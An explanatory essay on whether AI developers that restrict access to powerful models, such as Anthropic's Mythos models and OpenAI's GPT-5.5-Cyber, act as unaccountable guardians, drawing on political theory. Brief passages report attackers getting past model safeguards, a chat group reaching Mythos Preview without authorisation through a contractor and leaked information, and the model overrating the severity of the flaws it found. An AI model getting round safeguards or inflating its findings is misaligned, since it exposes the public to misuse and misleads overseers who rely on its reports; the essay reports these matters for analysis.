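# Should safety-motivated AI developers act as guardians over access to powerful AI?

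## What does it mean for a developer to act as a guardian?

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and, for the most part, decide who may use them. Some hold a model back, or admit only users they have vetted, because they judge that wider access would be dangerous. The developer is then deciding for many people who had no say, on the grounds that it understands the danger better than they do and means well. Political theorists call rule on those grounds guardianship and have argued about it since Plato. How well the term fits an AI company depends on what the company controls and who can overrule it.

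### The choice

Developers test new models before release, partly to learn whether they could help someone do serious harm, but the results are often inconclusive. In 2025, several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped prepare (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The companies released the models with additional safeguards, but they could instead have kept them in-house or offered them only to laboratories they trusted.

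The decision is hard because the same ability is often both useful and harmful. A model that finds flaws in software helps a hospital repair its systems and also helps a criminal break into them. Such an ability is called a dual-use capability. How much is lost by withholding it depends on who would otherwise have used it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, in *Democratising AI*, give the example of AI tools for drug discovery, which someone could easily repurpose to find new toxins for chemical weapons. Pharmaceutical researchers are the main people who would gain much from such a tool, so limiting it to them sacrifices fairly little. But almost every organisation runs software, so a developer that offers a flaw-finding model only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, leaves many defenders without it.

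The problem is most serious for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Last year's frontier model may be unremarkable now. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for models that come close to the best available in high-risk areas such as cyberattack and biology.

### Why only some releases are irreversible

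A trained model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, and they largely determine how the model responds to a given input. Anyone who has the file and computers powerful enough to run it can use the model.

A developer can sell the use of a model without giving customers its weights. Customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs use the model, and the model runs on the developer's servers. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can keep records, block certain requests, close an account or replace the model. The researcher Toby Shevlane introduced the term "structured access" for this arrangement. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it lets a developer enforce its rules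 of use, monitor use and revoke access.

The alternative is to publish the model's weights, which lets anyone download the model, run it and alter it, including by training it further until its safeguards stop working. The developer can no longer see what people do with the model. If it discovers a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but as Tse and colleagues point out, the correction only helps where other people choose to adopt it. Deleting the weights from the developer's own site doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Open-weight models, in the words of *Beyond the Binary* (2026), "come with no undo button", whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

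To comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic took them offline in June 2026, within days of unveiling them. It could end access that quickly because people used the models through servers and the weights were not public. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that two weeks later the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

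A developer can cut off a customer's access, but it cannot undo harm the customer has already done. Even when their weights are open, the largest models take a good deal of computing power and expertise to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of open frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

### The range of access decisions

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from systems that nobody outside the developer can use to systems that anyone can download with all their components. These levels differ mostly in the technical means of access. Describing who decides for whom requires a slightly different division.

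| Decision | Who can use the model | What the developer can do later |
|---|---|---|
| No release | The developer's own staff | Release it in any form |
| Restricted release | Users whom the developer has chosen or vetted | Add users, remove them, or withdraw the model |
| General release with safeguards | Any customer, usually through the developer's servers | Tighten the safeguards, close accounts, or withdraw the model |
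| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Publish new versions, while old copies stay in circulation |
| Refusal of one customer or use | Everyone else, or the same customer for other purposes | Lift the refusal |

A developer can move from one release option to another over time. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied possible harms between the stages. A developer that chooses "no release" may describe the model in public, or may tell nobody outside a small group of staff that it exists. In both cases the developer can keep using the model itself.

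An access restriction is only as effective as its enforcement. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model case by case to academic researchers and others, to prevent misuse, and within about a week someone had leaked them onto the public internet. The image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it through a hosted service. Seger and colleagues conclude that an access policy should be judged by its likely effect rather than its stated intent. Restrictions work better when the weights stay on the developer's servers, though Solaiman notes that a vetted user can still share a password or a screen.

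A developer that releases a model generally, with safeguards, still has much to decide. The safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring for suspicious patterns of use. These safeguards are imperfect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes tests in which sophisticated attackers who made ten attempts got past them about half the time. The developer also has to choose what the model should refuse. Solaiman gives the example of sexual content, which some cultures do not consider inherently unsafe but local law may still restrict. A developer with users worldwide has to settle such questions for people who disagree about them.

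### Plato's guardians and Dahl's

In the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates describe an ideal city with three classes. Producers do the work, auxiliaries defend the city, and guardians, the philosopher-kings, make the decisions. Socrates compares an ordinary city to a ship whose owner is strong but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors quarrel over the helm, although none of them has studied navigation or even knows that there is such a craft. The comparison treats ruling as a skill that few people have. Plato thought rulers also needed to be free of private interests that conflict with the city's, so his guardians live simply and in common, and do not know which children are their own.

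The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the idea its standard modern form, and did so in order to reject it. Guardianship, he argued, has drawn people across very different societies, from the followers of Confucius to Lenin's party with its special knowledge of the laws of history. In a lecture on nuclear weapons, Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, set out what true guardians would need:

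- **Moral understanding**, meaning a grasp of which ends are worth pursuing and what the public good consists in.
- **Instrumental knowledge**, or technical knowledge: how the world works, which options are feasible and what each would probably lead to.
- **Virtue**, in the old sense of the ability and the will to pursue the public good over one's own.

Dahl held that a sound policy decision always needs both moral understanding and technical knowledge. For an AI developer, technical knowledge would cover what a model can do and how attackers might use it. Moral understanding would help it judge how much risk is worth accepting for a given benefit, and who should bear that risk. A virtuous developer would make the same decision even when it cost the company money.

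These qualities do not by themselves make anyone a guardian, because a democracy also employs people for their knowledge and good character. The difference is whether anyone can take the power back. A central bank sets interest rates without asking the voters, but the legislature that created it can change its mandate. The bank's authority is delegated, meaning that experts hold it while other people or institutions can supervise them and take it back. Dahl insisted that under guardianship the people give up their authority permanently, which is different from delegating even all of it. They can then recover it only by revolution. Officials can also abuse delegated authority, which Dahl considered a serious but separate problem.

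Under guardianship, a qualified few make decisions on the grounds that they have superior knowledge and virtue, and the people affected can neither direct nor remove them.

### Where developers stand

AI developers decide who has access to dangerous capabilities because they built the models and hold the weights, not because anyone appointed them. Solaiman observed in 2023 that the organisations developing these systems largely determined how to release them, and no standards body existed to define a responsible release. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models, but Bengio and colleagues add that most such measures remain voluntary. Companies can therefore change the rules they set for themselves. In this respect developers are more like guardians than central banks, since no public body gave them a power that it could now withdraw.

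In other respects developers are very different from the guardians Dahl described, because they can be overruled without a revolution. The June 2026 directive did so in days. That same month, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the US administration. This was a restricted release in form, but the government had the final say over access, and OpenAI said publicly that it did not want the arrangement to become the long-term default. Customers can also take a developer to court for breach of contract, or switch to a rival. Late in 2025, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, so a refusal by one company may only delay access to a given level of ability.

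Rivals constrain a developer by giving refused customers another option, whereas a government can change the decision itself. Both of the government's interventions in June reduced access, and neither made a company serve someone it had turned away. The constraints also protect some people much better than others. American voters have some influence over the government that issued the directive, but the foreign nationals it shut out have none over either the government or the companies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators administer the tiers of access instead of developers. This would move the arrangement towards delegated authority wherever the public can hold the regulator to account.

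A developer therefore only partly fits the role of guardian. It fits best when it alone has a capability, no law covers its decision, and the people affected live under another government. The fit is weakest when several companies sell similar products and a regulator oversees them.

### Authority, legitimacy, accountability and consent

Developers clearly have power over access, because their decisions affect what other people can do. To have authority, they would also need a right to make decisions that bind others. An armed burglar, for example, has power over a household but no authority over it.

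Power is legitimate when someone rightfully holds and exercises it, whether or not each decision is correct. If a football referee wrongly disallows a goal, the decision still stands, and a spectator who saw the play better has no right to overrule it. Similarly, a developer could be correct that a model is too dangerous to release and still not have the right to decide that for everyone.

Accountability means having to give reasons to someone who can reverse the decision or impose a penalty. A tennis club's treasurer is accountable because the members who see the accounts can vote for a different treasurer. If the members had no vote, they could read the accounts but not act on them. Similarly, a developer that publishes its reasons for withholding a model is open about the decision, but it is accountable only if someone can reverse the decision or penalize the developer.

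Consent is agreement by someone who understands what is proposed and is free to refuse. A patient can consent to an operation once the surgeon has explained the risks, provided the patient can still refuse. A customer who accepts a developer's terms of use has given some consent, at least if there are other suppliers. Neither an applicant whom the developer turns away nor a person whose medical records are stolen with the help of a released model has consented to the developer's decision. Seger and colleagues argue that a decision to widen access derives its acceptability from the people it will affect, and they allow that those people may prefer to restrict access.

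## What has happened when developers restricted access?

### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early case is OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in plausible prose. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but published only its smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce disinformation and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Before the full release, it let a few research partners study the larger versions.

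When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also reported that people found GPT-2's text convincing, and that OpenAI's detection software recognised such text about 95% of the time, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone. The lack of strong evidence of misuse is hard to interpret, because the delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, society has since adjusted to the flaws of much stronger language models.

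OpenAI published GPT-2's weights at each stage of its release, whereas Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview's weights on servers and could add and remove users one at a time.

### What Anthropic said Mythos Preview could do

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Its reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker steal data, crash a machine or take control of it. Mythos Preview could also write exploits, the programs that take advantage of these flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, said AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at both tasks. It also said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

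Anthropic described three that developers had already repaired:

- A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It had gone unnoticed for 27 years.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, sat in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.
- Several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, together let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

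The company also gave Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, flaws from the web browser Firefox and asked them to write working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, quotes this comparison in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). He also found the OpenBSD repair in the project's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected that the caution was warranted in this case.

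Other outsiders later supported the central claim. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The model seems clearly to have been a large advance, but these results are weaker evidence of how much damage a general release would have done.

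### Who got access

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme to let organisations responsible for important software use Mythos Preview to find and repair its flaws before attackers had a similar model. The eleven launch partners were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and $4 million in donations to groups that work on the security of open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

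In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The White House reportedly objected that Anthropic lacked the computing power. Anthropic told Axios that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing additional users with the government, according to *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

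On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic attributes the expansion partly to several weeks of working closely with the US government (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The government therefore seems to have had some influence over who got access even before its export-control order later that month.

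About 200 organisations now had access, but Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Those outside the programme had to rely on weaker models or wait for companies inside it to fix the software they used.

### How Anthropic chose its partners

At the launch, Anthropic invited organisations rather than holding an open competition. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) described the group as "handpicked". Only people who maintained open-source software could apply for access, through an existing Anthropic programme. Other organisations spent two months lobbying the company behind the scenes, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

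The published criteria were broad. In April Anthropic looked for organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it said a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements before getting access.

These statements explain why a power company might qualify, but not why Anthropic would choose one power company over another. Neither announcement specified the security requirements, explained how Anthropic ranked candidates, named the people who made the decision, or described a way to appeal. Anthropic also declined to name the organisations it added in June, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports, so outsiders could not compare the full list with the criteria.

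Partners agreed to use the model for defensive work, which included simulated attacks on their own systems. Their agreements also contained confidentiality terms, which Anthropic said partners had requested because they were sharing sensitive findings and worried about becoming targets. But the terms limited how much the programme could help anyone outside it, and Anthropic loosened them in May. Babu reports in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* that partners could then share findings and tools with other companies, regulators, software maintainers or the public, provided they followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws responsibly.

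### How many flaws they found and fixed

Finding flaws was much easier than repairing them. Anthropic's second *Project Glasswing* post (May 22, 2026) says that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical, the two most serious levels. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 such vulnerabilities in its own systems. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

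Anthropic did publish such figures for a separate project, in which it used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source programs itself. By May 22 it had reported 530 serious flaws from these scans to the programs' maintainers, who had repaired 75. Counting flaws of every severity, it had reported 1,596 and the maintainers had repaired 97, according to figures from Anthropic's public dashboard that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

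Anthropic said the number was low partly because many of the reports were recent and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The company also acknowledged that it was adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

By November 2, the totals had risen to 5,087 reported flaws in 680 open-source projects and 629 repairs that Anthropic knew of (Anthropic, 2026). The share repaired had grown from about 6% in May to about 12%. These figures cover everything various Claude models found in Anthropic's own scans, but not what the partners found or fixed.

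Reports from an AI model can also be wrong. Anthropic usually either has one of six outside security firms reproduce a flaw before reporting it or sends it directly to the maintainers without that check. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% as real. But more than half of the 5,087 reports had gone directly to maintainers, and these may include false alarms.

The model also seems to overrate the severity of the flaws it finds. Nearly five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, compared Claude's severity ratings with those of the maintainers (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Among the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic did not say who had rated the partners' 10,000 flaws.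 If the model did, the true number of serious flaws could be much lower. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repaired flaws, while its detailed list included only 202.

Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic has not published the partners' findings. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in June in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He welcomed the discoveries but found something "fishy" about the data, and considered it a big problem that the company refused to release details and simply asked for trust.

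Anthropic says it withholds details because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. The software industry normally waits 90 days after a discovery, or about 45 days after a repair, before giving details. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding from its own scans, which is a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Outsiders can use the hash to check later that Anthropic has not changed those details. Anthropic's reason for withholding details of individual flaws is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the company gave no total for the partners' repairs, since a total would be of little use to an attacker.

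### The first unauthorised users

A handful of people in a private online chat group got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and so already had some access. The group then guessed the model's online location, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Two weeks later the group was still using the model, though not for cyberattacks.

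Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model through an outside supplier. The company said it had found no evidence that the activity extended beyond its suppliers or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*.

David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, was not surprised. He said that although there were few partner organisations, thousands of people inside them probably had access, and each additional person made a leak more likely. He also thought China must already have got hold of the model, reasoning that if a random chat group could get in, a capable state could too, but he offered no direct evidence. The incident does show that people outside a developer's approved organisations can use a model even when the weights never leave the developer's servers.

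### Fable for general use, Mythos for vetted users

On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic described them in its technical documentation as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 had extra safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos 5 had the relevant ones lifted.

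The release came sooner than Anthropic's statements had suggested. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not built safeguards robust enough to release such abilities generally, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It had also explained that cybersecurity safeguards need to be strong and precise, because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. With Fable 5, Anthropic seems to have avoided the problem by giving up some precision. When the safeguards flag a request, a weaker model answers instead (at first, Claude Opus 4.8). An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would go to the weaker model. Users see a message when this happens, according to *Behold Mythos!*, although Fable 5 also had some hidden limits on AI research.

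Because Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, withholding it kept people outside Project Glasswing from using it even for harmless tasks such as ordinary programming or data analysis. They could use Fable 5 for those tasks, and Anthropic restricted mainly the dangerous uses.

The June export-control order interrupted access to both models within days. DW reported that when the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, it did not reveal how it vetted them or on what grounds.

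In August Anthropic widened access in another way, by offering Mythos 5 inside security products that return only a particular result, such as a suggested repair (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). It reasoned that the greatest risk arises when a user can instruct a model directly. A hospital could use one of these products to fix its software, but could not ask the model behind it to write an exploit.

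Since October 6, security workers have also been able to apply for direct access through a revised scheme with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out who qualifies:

- **Defense Access** is open to individuals and organisations, for work such as analysing malicious software and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals have to prove their identity with a government document.
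- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks in order to test a system's defences. Applicants need evidence of professional competence, such as certificates or published work, and up to 75 people can use the access.
- **Specialized Access** is for testing critical systems such as power grids and the software that controls aircraft. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application in collaboration with the US government. Existing members of Project Glasswing moved into this tier.

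The criteria are far more detailed than those for Project Glasswing, so a security firm can now tell in advance roughly what it needs to show. Anthropic still doesn't promise to admit everyone who meets them. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but the published rules mention no appeal to anyone else. The rules also let Anthropic narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

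The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that individuals and companies can buy, although weaker models still answer many questions about biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, and biologists now have their own verification programme. By default, Anthropic keeps data from users of both versions for 30 days to look for misuse.

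### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI loosens safeguards for vetted users through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on May 7, describes three levels of access. Any customer could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Defenders whose identity and work OpenAI had verified could use the same model with fewer refusals. The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was the most permissive, and OpenAI offered it in a limited preview to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure.

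OpenAI illustrated the difference between its access levels with a publicly known security flaw. When a user asked for a program that exploited the flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a tool for checking whether a system was affected. For a verified defender, the model wrote the exploit for use in an authorised test environment. It would not run the exploit against a live system on the internet, but GPT-5.5-Cyber would. Safeguards still blocked verified defenders from activities such as stealing passwords and attacking other people's systems.

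From June 1, individuals using the most permissive models also had to turn on stronger account protection, which makes it harder for an outsider to take over an approved login. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems resisted such attacks.

Anthropic withheld a whole model, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and reserved only its more permissive behaviour for vetted users. OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI also admitted more people. It had opened the previous version, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of developers, Neowin reported, while Anthropic was admitting a few dozen organisations. That comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which had judged its model too dangerous to release even with the safeguards it then had.

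Since June the two companies' approaches have looked much more alike. Both sell a safeguarded model to everyone, loosen the safeguards for people they have vetted, and decide for themselves who counts as a legitimate defender. OpenAI said it expected access to broaden as its verification methods improved, but its May announcement described no way to challenge a refusal.

### Who decided, and who could object

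| Case | Who decided | Who got access | For how long | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | OpenAI | Everyone to the smaller versions, a few research partners to the larger ones | Nine months, until the full release | Critics in public, with no formal appeal |
| Mythos Preview (2026) | Anthropic, in discussion with the US government | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Nine weeks, until the release of Fable 5 | The White House reportedly did; no published appeal for refused organisations |
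| Mythos 5 to 5.2 | Anthropic, with the US government for the highest security tier | Vetted security and biology users | Since June 2026, with an interruption | Refused security applicants can reapply to Anthropic after seven days |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | OpenAI | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | From May 2026, with no announced end date | No appeal in the launch announcement |

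## Is refusing access a way of ruling over other people?

Some philosophers object to rule by experts. David Estlund, for example, denies that knowing better makes anyone the boss. These objections apply only to experts who rule over others, and a developer that turns customers away may not be ruling over anyone.

### The freedom to refuse

Suppose a stranger asks a locksmith to teach him to pick locks, and she refuses. She does not govern him by refusing, because he still has every option he had before he asked. A developer that declines to sell a model seems to be in the same position, since it owns the model and gives no orders.

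The law has long protected this freedom. In 1793 the English Court of King's Bench held that "no custom of the realm, or legal obligation" compelled an ordinary tradesman to take on work, according to an essay in Public Discourse (2022). In *Freedom and Coercion*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1981) defended it on philosophical grounds, arguing that a seller normally coerces nobody by setting a high price or strict terms, because an offer to sell adds to the options the buyer already has.

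In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick accepted that people may not take something unowned for themselves if losing the use of it leaves others worse off. But he argued that a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals stays within this limit even if he refuses to sell it except on his own terms. Other people can still buy the same chemicals, and they are no worse off than before he invented the drug, even if they will die without it. A developer could make the same argument about a model built with chips and electricity that others can also buy.

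A developer may even have a duty to refuse. A locksmith who trains a man she believes to be a burglar shares the blame for his burglaries. The philosopher Seth Lazar is a critic of technology companies' power, but he similarly argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) that someone who knowingly gives another person the means to do something is more implicated in it than someone who fails to prevent it.

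However, the comparison with Nozick's researcher is imperfect, because a model that finds software flaws can create the danger it would protect against, while a drug locked in a safe cannot make anyone ill. Someone may steal the model or gain access through a contractor, as an online chat group did with Mythos Preview. A company that cannot use the model for defence might then be worse off than if nobody had built it.

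### Power without commands

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar says that one person has power over another when they can significantly affect the other's interests, options, or beliefs and desires, but not vice versa. Suppose Alice wants a trade secret from Bob, who works for a competitor. She could threaten to break his arm unless he tells her, or she could hack his computer so that his emails reach her automatically. The hack would take away Bob's option of keeping the secret without Alice giving him any orders.

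Software often controls people in this second way. Meta put a four-foot boundary around each user's avatar in its virtual world, Horizons. Users could no longer get close enough to touch strangers, so Meta did not need to order them not to.

Lazar imagines an extreme version, an online city called Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their time and software makes every forbidden act impossible. The residents never have to obey a law because they can't break one, but they could still reasonably ask what gave the designers the right to decide what everyone can do. So a developer may be ruling over people even if it never gives them an order.

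Owning the product does not settle the matter either. During the COVID-19 pandemic, phone apps for tracing people who had been near an infected person worked well on iPhones and Android phones only if they used a Bluetooth system built by Apple and Google. The companies designed the system in a way that protected privacy but could not support human contact tracers. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance. He objects that they decided for everyone, when the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

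Power in this broad sense is very common. A baker, for example, has a little power over what the neighbourhood eats for breakfast. Lazar therefore considers how strongly the power affects people, how much of their lives it covers, and how many people are subject to it compared with how few hold it. He also distinguishes power from governing, which means deciding, applying and enforcing the rules of an institution or community. A company that sends people targeted adverts has some power over them, but a company whose software blocks copyright infringement is also enforcing a rule.

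A developer comes close to governing when it writes rules about who counts as a legitimate security researcher, checks applicants against them and closes the accounts of people who break them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), argues that the developers of frontier models hold public authority in practice when they set conditions on access worldwide, although no public has authorised them.

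None of this makes the locksmith a ruler. Lazar accepts that some decisions properly belong to the individual, and how the locksmith spends her evenings is surely one of them. It is hard to say when a decision about access to a model stops being that kind of decision.

### Domination by a kind supplier

Republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American party, defines freedom as having no master. A slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Republican theorists call it domination when someone has unchecked power to interfere with another person, even if they use that power kindly. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to technology companies and argues that ordinary citizens have great difficulty gaining comparable power over them.

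A developer can dominate the customers it admits as well as those it refuses. Suppose a hospital uses a restricted model to check every software update. If the developer can end the hospital's access at will, the hospital has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and its security staff might hesitate to criticise the model in public. This is true even if the developer never cuts anyone off.

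A defender of the freedom to refuse would answer that withholding a service is not interference, which seems right for a hospital that has never had the model. But a hospital that dismissed its outside testers because it had the model could be worse off after losing access than if it had never signed up. For Hayek, an action can be coercive only if it leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Cutting off a dependent customer can meet that condition, though refusing to supply a new one usually doesn't.

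Lazar does not rely on the republican idea, because he thinks removing every possibility of domination is neither feasible nor desirable. He has a point, since a hospital also depends on its electricity company and would gain little from building its own power station. But the company normally cannot cut off the hospital whenever it likes.

### Businesses that had to serve everyone

The judges who protected ordinary tradesmen in 1793 made an exception for carriers, porters and ferrymen, who had to do the work people brought them. According to EBSCO's *Common carriers*, British law required businesses that carried goods or passengers for the public to serve everyone who applied and charge reasonable rates.

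American courts applied similar rules to newer services. In *Public Grain & Stock Exchange v. Western Union Telegraph Co.*, an Illinois case from 1883, a board of trade had told Western Union not to send the board's market prices to one exchange. The court held that if Western Union sent the prices to others, it had to send them to everyone. The case is a somewhat closer comparison for AI because the exchange needed information rather than transport.

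These duties had limits. An American telephone company could refuse to connect a brothel, for example, because the service would have helped the brothel break the law. A developer with a duty to serve the public could therefore refuse to supply criminals, but it would need a good reason to refuse anyone else.

Scholars disagree about why the law singled out these businesses. Some point to monopoly, since a traveller at a river may find only one ferry. *The Innkeeper's Tale* (1996) instead traces the innkeeper's duty to concern about crime at inns. In *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities*, the legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman (2018) draws on the history of public utilities to propose regulating a service as infrastructure based on its scale, how necessary it is, and how vulnerable people are to whoever controls it. The same considerations could apply to AI developers, although the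 law does not class them with ferrymen.

Even strong defenders of property accept some limits. Nozick held that the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, and that the owner of an island may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea. Hayek thought that someone who controls all the water in an oasis can coerce the people who depend on it. An article in Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, objects that Hayek's view is inconsistent, because he did not think a famous painter coerces anyone by refusing a commission.

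Hayek and Nozick disagree about medicine, which is closer to the case of AI. Hayek wanted the law to require a doctor to help when no one else can perform an urgent operation. Nozick thought that the only surgeon able to perform an operation does not violate his limit on property, because she has taken nothing from anyone. He may be right that she wrongs nobody by refusing, but she still has the power to decide who lives, even though she took nothing to get it. Whether a developer rules over people likewise depends on what they can do without access to its model, however fairly the developer came to own it.

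### Three tests

Three tests help to distinguish an ordinary refusal from an exercise of public power.

The first is whether the customer can get a substitute, meaning something about as good, in time and on reasonable terms. The comparison has to be between abilities rather than products, because a hospital that can buy Fable 5 still cannot use the flaw-finding abilities that Anthropic reserves for Mythos 5. Having several sellers also doesn't help applicants if all the sellers turn them away.

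People can disagree about whether a restricted model has a substitute. In June 2026, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the US government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Many of them regularly used other models for security work. They were asking the government to lift its order against Anthropic's newest models, so they had a reason to play down how unusual the models were. Still, their statement counts against a developer's decision to restrict a model because of its exceptional abilities.

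The second test is whether exclusion causes a serious loss. *Hayek's Conception of Freedom* quotes Hayek's threshold, that the service must be crucial to a person's existence or to preserving what they most value. Being denied a convenient writing assistant falls well short of this. Being denied a security tool could meet it, because attackers could still exploit the flaws the tool would have found. The Associated Press reports that Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that Anthropic's tool had broken into almost all of the US government's classified systems within hours. If even those systems had so many flaws, an ordinary company's probably do too.

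The third test is whether people outside the contract bear the effects. A customer who dislikes a developer's terms can look for another supplier, but that customer's own clients may not know that the developer exists. Lazar argues that individual consent cannot justify power whose effects fall on other people. Outsiders can also suffer when a developer grants access, for instance if the customer turns out to be a criminal. The test can therefore show that a decision affects the public, but not which decision would be right.

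A developer has considerable power over a customer who has no substitute for its AI and would suffer a serious loss without access. If outsiders would suffer too, the developer also has power over the public. The availability of substitutes, the size of the loss and the harm to outsiders are all matters of degree, so many real cases will fall in between.

### A hospital network

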